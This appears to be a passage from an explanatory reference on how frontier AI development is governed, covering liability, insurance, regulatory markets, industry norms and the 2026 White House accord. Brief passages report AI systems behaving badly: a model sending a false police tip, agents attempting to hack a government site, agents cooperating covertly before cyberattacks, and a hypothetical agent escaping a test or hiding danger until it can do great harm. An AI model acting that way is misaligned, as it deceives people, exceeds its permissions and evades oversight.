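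Rules like these cost small companies proportionally more. A $5 million audit takes 10 percent of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, but 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) therefore sets thresholds. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

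These thresholds spare nearly every start-up. But a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing wouldn't count as large either, however powerful its model. Many of the new independent laboratories have no commercial product.

The July version would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects to replacing working laws with one that courts might strike down, and points out that the bill would let employees report incidents but wouldn't protect them from being fired for it. An earlier draft had strong whistleblower protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been revising the bill to override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Lotz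 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes Amodei as also wanting federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

Eleven related bills cleared a House committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, so the bill may well change again. Even after it passed, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and frontier developers would probably release several new models in that time. Amodei's waiting period would depend less on agencies acting quickly, because it starts automatically and officials need to act only to extend it.

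### Who regulates the regulators

Critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation to keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the agency meant to restrain it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it in October 2025. After Amodei's November essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let established developers write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei had not considered how to control the officials who could shut AI down.

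A company's support for a rule isn't enough to show capture. The two developers in the race would ask for an enforced safety rule even if nobody else could enter the market, because it would raise their payoffs from 31 to 51. A better test is who bears the burden. A rule that made harmless small developers pay for audits would look like capture. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would restrict the leaders most and help others catch up. But any company that reached the frontier later would face the full burden of compliance, and companies that helped to write the rules might have shaped them around their own methods.

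Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) models regulators as players with their own interests. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Enforcement takes effort, so a regulator that gains nothing from it will be lenient. Developers can then ignore the rules, and users have no reason to trust the systems.

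*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets out the users' payoffs in this game. Users get nothing if they don't adopt a system, a benefit if they adopt a safe one, and a smaller benefit or a loss if they adopt an unsafe one. If a safe system is worth 10 to a user and an unsafe one −20, the user should adopt only if the chance that the developer follows the rules is above two thirds. Developers who want customers therefore gain from a regulator that users trust.

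Alalawi and colleagues found two ways to get regulators to do their job. Governments can reward regulators that perform well, which produces some safe development and trust as long as the AI isn't too risky for users. Or users can base their trust on the regulator's record, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive. The later paper *Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as checking a developer less often over repeated dealings, and warns that companies may otherwise shift growing risks onto their users.

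Users can judge a regulator only if they can see what it finds, and CAISI can no longer publish its assessments. A catastrophe would also harm people who don't use AI, but they have even less influence because they can't punish a lenient regulator by refusing to adopt a product. They would have to punish it by voting, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

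## Private regulators, insurance and liability

A developer that had to pay for every harm it caused would want to be careful even when no official was watching. Private remedies use prices and contracts to bring developers closer to that position. Most still need the government to decide who owes what and enforce payment.

### Why people can't simply bargain over the risk

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties to a harm can sometimes settle it between themselves. Suppose an AI company would save 50 by skipping a security test, and a hospital would lose an average of 80 from the cyberattacks that followed. If the hospital has a right to compensation, the company runs the test, because skipping it would save 50 but cost 80 in compensation. If the company has the right to skip the test, the hospital can offer it 60 to run it, and both gain.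 The test takes place either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

This works only if bargaining takes little time and money. Coase thought that regulation might work better for harms such as smoke, which affect many people. If a million people share the loss of 80, each would do better to let the others pay the company, as in Olson's latent groups. If each of them instead had a right to refuse the risk, one person could block a release that benefited nearly everyone, or demand a large payment for agreeing to it.

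Uncertainty makes a bargain even harder. People often don't know whether an AI system puts them at risk, how likely the harm is, or whether the company would run the test after taking their money. They would need somebody to check the company for them.

### Oversight that developers have to buy

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private companies do the checking. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, developed the design further. It has five steps:

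1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars.
2. Companies and non-profits work out how to achieve the outcome and apply for a licence to regulate.
3. Each developer has to hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
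5. The government audits the private regulators to see whether they achieve the outcome.

Hadfield and Clark want to correct two weaknesses of existing regulation. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. When they leave the details to industry bodies, those bodies make choices about values that elected governments should make. A regulatory market would let the government set the goal and reward private regulators for finding better ways to meet it. A regulator of banks, for example, might build software that samples transactions automatically. A private regulator could also get licences in several countries, so developers would not have to deal with a different one in each.

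China's standard for generative AI, an example of detailed government rules, requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. These rules are clear to developers, but Hadfield and Clark point out that their effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. In a regulatory market, the government might set the two percentages and let competing regulators write the questions.

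The fifth step is much harder for catastrophes than for car accidents. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 5 percent chance. After five years, the first regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the second still has a 77 percent chance. The government would usually see no difference between their records, so it would have to judge their methods, which requires much of the technical skill it was relying on private regulators to provide. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem.

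### Why a paid regulator may be lenient

A private regulator can win clients by requiring less of them. Suppose one charges a fee of 5 and requires tests that cost 40, while another charges 10 and requires tests that cost 10. A developer saves 25 by choosing the second, even though its fee is twice as high.

Credit rating agencies are the usual precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that got Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so leniency doesn't explain all of their mistakes.

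Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI audit would be harder to repeat than a pollution reading, because two competent testers may disagree about what a model can do.

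A government might instead pay private regulators for every unsafe developer they catch, to make them stricter. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) found in *Both eyes open* that this can fail completely. They added private regulators to the race model by Han and colleagues. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, while a careless regulator catches nobody. Developers can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be.

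Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a "bounty", a regulator gets 1.2 only when it catches unsafe development. Under a "vigilant" payment, it always gets 1.2 unless it misses unsafe development that it should have caught. The regulators' average payoffs are:

| What developers do | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
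|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row is the most important because it describes developers who respond to the quality of oversight. A careful regulator deters them from acting unsafely, so it finds nothing and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tools, and the developers become unsafe again. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for deterring them.

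Vigilant payments are also imperfect. If developers are safe whatever happens, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become complacent and unsafe development can return. In the dilemma zone of the race model, many, but not all, of the simulated regulators became careful.

The vigilant scheme also assumes that the government discovers what a careless regulator missed. If it discovers only a quarter of these failures, a careless regulator usually keeps its payment. In the middle row, the payment would then have to exceed 4, instead of 1, to make care worthwhile. Bova and colleagues found that regulatory markets balanced safety against needless delay better than direct government regulation when the level of risk was uncertain, but they stress that the government still needs a strong ability to monitor AI companies itself.

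### What California enacted

California adopted parts of this design in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by the start of 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of the systems and controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

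| Regulatory market | California's two laws |
|---|---|
| The government sets an outcome | The state sets criteria for verifiers, but no level of safety that a model has to reach |
| It licenses private regulators | Verifiers can apply for recognition, and compliance auditors have to register |
| Developers have to hire one | Neither law requires a developer to hire one |
| Private regulators can impose requirements and fines | The laws give auditors neither power |
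| The government checks whether they achieve the outcome | The state can remove auditors for misconduct, but recognised verifiers report each year on their methods and not on their clients' safety |

California has therefore created a supply of approved auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Other laws could create demand for these auditors. Illinois already requires some audits, and under the federal FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would review the largest developers. MLex (2026) expects other states to pass laws like California's next year.

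Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to seek approval. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a draft under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either benefit would have brought certifiers many customers, but it would also have given developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to treat it as decisive.

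Both laws let the company under review pay for the work. SB 813 requires the state to consider whether a verifier refuses payment that depends on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have also banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final version lets them join the company as soon as they finish, so an auditor who hopes for a job offer still has a reason to be lenient.

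AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the company a report describing each fault it finds and any evidence it couldn't see, but doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Customers and rivals therefore may not learn what an auditor found, which limits how much the audits can build trust between developers.

### Liability, and companies that can't pay

Liability law makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened. Damages work like the fines in the race model, except that the victims have to detect the breach and go to court. They give a developer a reason to spend money on precautions, but only up to the amount it expects to pay.

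Suppose an accident would cost the public 10,000, and a precaution that costs 30 a year would cut its annual chance from 1 to 0.5 percent. The precaution saves the public an average of 50, so it is worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on its finances and on the courts:

| Developer's situation | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving | Does it spend 30? |
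|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| It has assets of only 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 | No |
| It can pay in full, but victims win only half their cases | 50 | 25 | 25 | No |
| It has 2,000 but has to insure for 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | Yes |

Legal scholars call the company in the second row "judgment-proof", because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had assets of at least 6,000. The largest AI developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

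Compulsory insurance corrects the incentive in the last row if the insurer charges a fair premium and lowers it for careful developers. A developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because a policy for the full 10,000 costs 100 a year, while its own expected loss without insurance is only 20. The insurer also has to be able to see whether the developer takes the precaution. If it can't, it charges careful and careless developers the same premium, and a developer has no reason to spend the 30 on the precaution.

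The liability rule also affects developers' incentives. Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when even experts disagree about what that means for a frontier model. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to delay a release that is too dangerous even with every known precaution. A summary on the website of LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. For uninsurable catastrophic risks, it recommends larger punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation.

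### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil developed the case for punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and might leave no working courts, so Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for that risk earlier, when a developer causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

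Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000,000, and a 10 percent chance of a smaller, related accident that would cost 500. The catastrophe adds 1,000 to the expected harm, but the developer will never pay for it. If a court adds 10,000 in punitive damages to the 500 whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay 10 percent of 10,500, or 1,050, which equals the expected harm from both.

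Weil's method requires far less money than the deposit Tan proposed, because the developer pays in the cases where it can afford to. Weil would require insurance to make sure that it can.

American law makes this difficult. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 20 times the compensation. California, home to several of the leading developers, doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages.

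The court must also estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it estimates one in 10,000, the right award is 1,000, but if it estimates one in 100, the right award is 100,000. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ at least this widely.

Finally, the method works only if small accidents tend to happen before large ones. Weak security that lets an AI agent escape from a test might cause several near misses before anything worse happens. But if a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand.

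### What insurers will cover

Some insurers have begun to cover AI risks, while others have moved to exclude them. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a customer's AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission to exclude AI risks from business policies.

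The new insurance products mainly cover businesses for everyday errors made by the AI they use. An insurer can measure how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer and set a price accordingly, but it has no comparable data for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Another difficulty for insurers is that one fault can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and the losses happen only when that model fails, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs to have $1 billion available instead of $20 million.

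*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring developers to buy insurance specifically for catastrophic harms, preferably from a specialised insurer or one they own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not insure itself through a subsidiary, because it would still bear the loss and nobody else would have a reason to check it. With a jointly owned insurer, each developer pays part of the cost of its rivals' accidents, so it has a financial reason to want those rivals inspected. The insurer would need nearly as much access as an embedded evaluator, because a questionnaire wouldn't reveal much about a frontier model.

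American nuclear power companies share risk in a similar way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that amount, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accidents. A similar scheme for AI would have few members to share the cost, and a fault common to all their models could bankrupt them at the same time.

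### Customers, lenders and shareholders

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that ordinary business decisions could reward safety even where no law requires it. It discusses insurance, auditing, procurement (the rules large organisations follow when buying) and due diligence (the checks investors make before investing). If developers published their risks in a standard form, buyers and investors could compare them. The paper does not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

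Large customers are in the best position to demand independent audits. A bank can refuse to buy a model that hasn't been audited, and it can afford to hire people who understand the report. But the bank cares about failures that would cost it money, and it gains very little by paying extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because that benefit is shared by everyone. Companies that depend on curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, didn't buy its support contracts either, even though part of the risk was their own.

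Lenders tend to be more cautious than shareholders. Suppose a developer owes 100 and can follow a careful plan that leaves it with 150, or a reckless one that leaves it with 220 half the time and nothing otherwise:

| | Lenders get on average | Shareholders get on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Reckless plan | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The reckless plan is worse overall, but shareholders prefer it because they keep the gains and the lenders take most of the loss. A lender could therefore make its loan conditional on insurance or an outside audit. But it would be protecting only its 100, and would have no reason to prevent harm that cost the developer nothing.

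Shareholders with stakes across the industry have different interests from those who own a single company. In the earlier example of four developers with a shared reputation, none would pay for the testing alone. A pension fund with equal stakes in all four would want the testing, since spending 40 would save the group 100. The fund might also count the damage to its other investments. But it can't make the companies test if their founders control the votes, and a fund that made rivals compete less could face problems under competition law.

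Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to disclose the main risks of investing in them. Outsiders therefore learn things that a private company could keep to itself, and shareholders can sue if the disclosures are misleading. An AI developer would have to warn investors about a lawsuit that could ruin it, but a danger to the public matters to investors only if somebody could make the company pay for the harm, or if it would hurt sales. Stronger liability would also make these disclosures more useful, because more of the harm to outsiders would become a risk to shareholders.

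## Industry norms, forums and voluntary commitments

The third remedy in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review is for developers to write and enforce their own rules, which they can do without waiting for a new law. But a developer that breaks its promise to follow them may lose only its rivals' goodwill. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise will hold only if that goodwill is worth more to the developer than what it would gain by cheating.

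### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom published her design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990), after comparing groups that had managed a pasture, forest, canal or fishery for generations with groups that had failed. The last column applies each principle to frontier developers at the end of 2026.

| Principle | Example from the field | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource | Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, draw up a list of who may fish each season | Partly. The leading companies are obvious, but new ones keep arriving |
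| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more pay more | In Törbel, Switzerland, nobody may graze more cows in summer than they can feed through the winter | Partly. Companies write rules for their own models, which soon change |
| 3. People who live under the rules can help change them | Spanish irrigators elect their own officials | The companies can, but the public can't |
| 4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users | A fisher in Alanya notices at once if another boat is in his spot | Barely. Companies mostly report on themselves |
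| 5. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders | A small fine at first, and in the end loss of access | No |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Valencia's water court meets every week | No |
| 7. The government lets users organise | Officials accept the fishers' list | Mostly, within the limits of competition law |
| 8. Large systems have several layers | Canal groups belong to a federation | Partly. There are company boards, an industry forum and national testing institutes, but no settled division of work |

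A review of 91 later studies by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) broadly supported the list, though these were studies of natural resources.

Voluntary arrangements do not all include the same companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the main industry body, had six member companies by mid-2024, and six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, but only four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were in both groups. Anyone who downloads a powerful open-weight model can also modify it without joining any such group.

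Monitoring is slower than in the Alanya fishery, where a fisher would know the same morning whose boat had broken the rules, because most of the relevant activity happens on private computers. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) consists largely of incidents that companies disclosed themselves. In October, Anthropic reported that in July one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Outsiders caught some of the other incidents. The research laboratory Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June, but Transluce didn't report this to the Canadian government until 28 September. Even then, it couldn't say with confidence that the agents were OpenAI's.

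Without reliable monitoring, penalties are hard to apply fairly. Developers could penalise a careless rival by refusing to share research with it or criticising it publicly, but they have no agreed scale of penalties. They also have no equivalent of Valencia's court, so if two companies disagree about whether a test meets a shared standard, nobody can give a ruling both have agreed to accept.

Developers have some advantages over Ostrom's villagers, since there are only a few of them, their staff move between companies, and they can afford good auditors. But two differences make Ostrom's principles less useful here. Small first penalties work when the first offence does little damage, as when a fisher takes one extra catch, but a single reckless AI release might do irreversible harm. The villagers also suffered when they overused their pasture, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall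 on outsiders. Developers could therefore satisfy all eight principles and still agree on a level of safety that was too low for everyone else.

### The five factors behind a company's choice

Ostrom's principles describe whole institutions. Askell and colleagues instead ask when one company would choose to cooperate. Let p be the probability, in the company's view, that its rival will cooperate. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it cheats on a cooperating rival, and d if both defect. It should cooperate if

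p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

In the assurance game in the first section of this reference, a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, so a company should cooperate if p is above 50 percent. Each of the five factors makes this condition easier to meet:

| Factor | How it could come about | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Developers let outsiders inspect their testing | p rises | 50%, as before |
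| Shared upside | Careful developers pool research that helps them all | a rises from 4 to 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Customers stay with a careful developer even if its rival is faster | b rises from 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Customers avoid a developer that skipped tests its rival carried out | c falls from 3 to 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Developers realise how much a race would cost them all | d falls from 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

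In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains more by cheating on a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it, so trust isn't enough. Developers first have to increase the benefits of mutual cooperation or reduce the gains from cheating. In a game of chicken, trust makes matters worse, because a company that expects its rival to give way has more reason to be reckless.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies:

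- Correct false beliefs, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on shared problems, for example by building datasets for safety research.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny.
- Reward high standards with praise, money or early access to the newest chips, and use legal penalties to deter some forms of development.

One proposal is for two companies to open up gradually, each revealing a little more after the other has done the same, so that neither risks much at any one step. Total openness would expose private data and could help people misuse the systems.

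A company can also promise in advance to give up the race. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Rivals who believed this would have less reason to fear that being careful would make them lose to OpenAI. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

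### When a code of ethics spreads

By 2019 at least 84 documents set out ethical principles for AI, most of them less than four years old. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) ask when researchers would follow such a code if nobody enforced it. They cite a study by McNamara and colleagues (2018) in which codes of ethics had almost no effect on the behaviour of technology professionals.

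The model has a population of 100 researchers divided into groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with 1 unit and can follow the code at a cost c. If enough members of a group follow it, the group avoids any further loss. Otherwise, with probability r, every member loses a fraction m of their unit. Both r and m describe the danger as the researchers perceive it, so following the code is worthwhile only if they believe that failure would hurt them.

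One researcher's choice matters only if it brings the group up to the required number. Suppose half the group must follow the code, following it lowers a researcher's payoff by 0.1, the expected loss if too few do is 0.5 (r × m), and each colleague follows the code with probability one half.

| Group size | Chance that one researcher's choice is decisive | Average benefit of following the code | Cost |
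|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 17.6% | 0.09 | 0.1 |

So following the code is worthwhile in the small group but not in the large one. It would be worthwhile in both if the cost were only 0.05 or the average loss were 0.9. LaCroix and Mohseni simulate researchers who tend to copy more successful colleagues but sometimes make mistakes or experiment. They also find that codes do best when the group is small, the cost is low and people think failure would be serious.

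This suggests that a laboratory's own rule about which experiments need a second opinion is more likely to work than a declaration for the whole field. But r and m don't include harm to outsiders, which many of these codes are meant to prevent. The model also assumes that everyone who promises to follow the code does so, and companies have not always kept their promises.

### Promises with a penalty attached

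*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models a race in which developers can commit to safety and then break that commitment. Peers or an institution sanction developers who break it, but not those who never made it.

The payoffs from the race in which unsafe developers go one and a half times as fast show how this can help. Suppose a developer that signs holds back only if its rival signs too:

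| What two developers do | Average payoff to each if the risk of disaster is 60% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign and keep their promise | 51 | 51 |
| At least one refuses, so both hurry | 31 | 62 |

The two developers sign the agreement when the risk is 60 percent, because refusing would leave both worse off, and refuse when it is 20 percent. A law that punished all unsafe development would hold them to 51 in both cases. Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments with sanctions gave good results in all the short races they studied, and avoided the over-regulation that a blanket punishment can cause. As in their earlier models, though, they judged results only by how well the developers did. If an accident would also harm the public, two developers might refuse to sign an agreement that the public badly needed.

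The sanction for breaking a commitment has to outweigh the gain, so it has to be larger when violations are harder to detect. Developers also need to know who has signed and whether the commitment still applies. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors, and these are hard to rely on because outsiders may not know whether the conditions are met.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

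Actual commitments have been weaker than those in the model, because none of the main ones included a penalty. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, according to a fact sheet reproduced by Longterm Wiki. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

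In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but it leaves rivals and the public unable to tell a careful company from one that has done nothing.

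At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later, and by late 2025 the evaluation organisation METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The promise had some visible effect, although several companies had begun writing frameworks before Seoul, and each company chose its own limits.

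Outsiders tried to enforce the Seoul promises in a dispute with Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on the model's safety until some weeks later. In August, when the model had been on sale for months, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment. Google said it was keeping its promises, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

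### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

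Companies have good reason to share information about attacks and accidents. If criminals find a way around one developer's safeguards, the same method may work on another's, and an accident at either company hurts the reputation of both. Warning other developers also gives away little. But a report on a dangerous new capability can show rivals how far ahead the company is and perhaps how to catch up. If developers behave as the theory predicts, they will report attacks promptly but delay reporting dangerous capabilities.

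The Forum doesn't publish enough for outsiders to check this. Its members also can't share incidents they haven't noticed, and companies found some of the incidents of 2026 only when they searched old records. In Ostrom's terms, the Forum helps members learn from each other but does little to check whether they keep their promises.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The two-page document describes four layers of control. The last column of the table gives the dates that the companies and the administration agreed to on 3 December, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with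 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
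| External auditor | An outsider assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company deals with problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord goes further than the 2023 pledges in one respect, by calling for someone outside each company to check its work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has minimum standards to be audited against.

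The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Nothing in the four layers gives rivals or the public a right to see the findings, so the audits may improve safety inside each company without doing much for trust between companies. Outsiders can't compare the results with the government's methods either. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it.

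The administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that misses a deadline may face embarrassment and an angry president, which could matter a good deal if it wants government contracts. But that is a poor substitute for graduated penalties, because nobody knows in advance what the penalty for a breach will be or whether the president will treat two offenders alike. The accord also leaves companies free to develop AI as fast as they like, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

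The companies agreed to meet regularly and write shared standards, which could eventually provide the rules and dispute procedures the industry lacks. The December meeting at least set dates for some general promises, so by February 2027 it should be possible to ask each company whether it has an auditor and whether its board committee has met.

### What researchers choose not to publish

Researchers also have norms about what to publish, some of which predate the company pledges. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages until November. Askell and colleagues describe this as an experiment in responsible publication, and mention a similar one by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But by August two graduate students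 had published their own copy of the largest model. Withholding a model is a weakest-link good, because it fails as soon as one capable group publishes.

The delay still gave researchers time to study how people might misuse the model. Computer security has a more settled version of this norm. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and the deadline stops it from ignoring the report. This approach is harder to apply to an AI model's dangerous ability, because there may be no fix.

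Conferences can enforce norms because researchers need their papers accepted. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, and its reviewers can flag papers for an ethics review. Such norms are easier to enforce than most codes of ethics, but companies don't need to submit their most valuable research to a conference.

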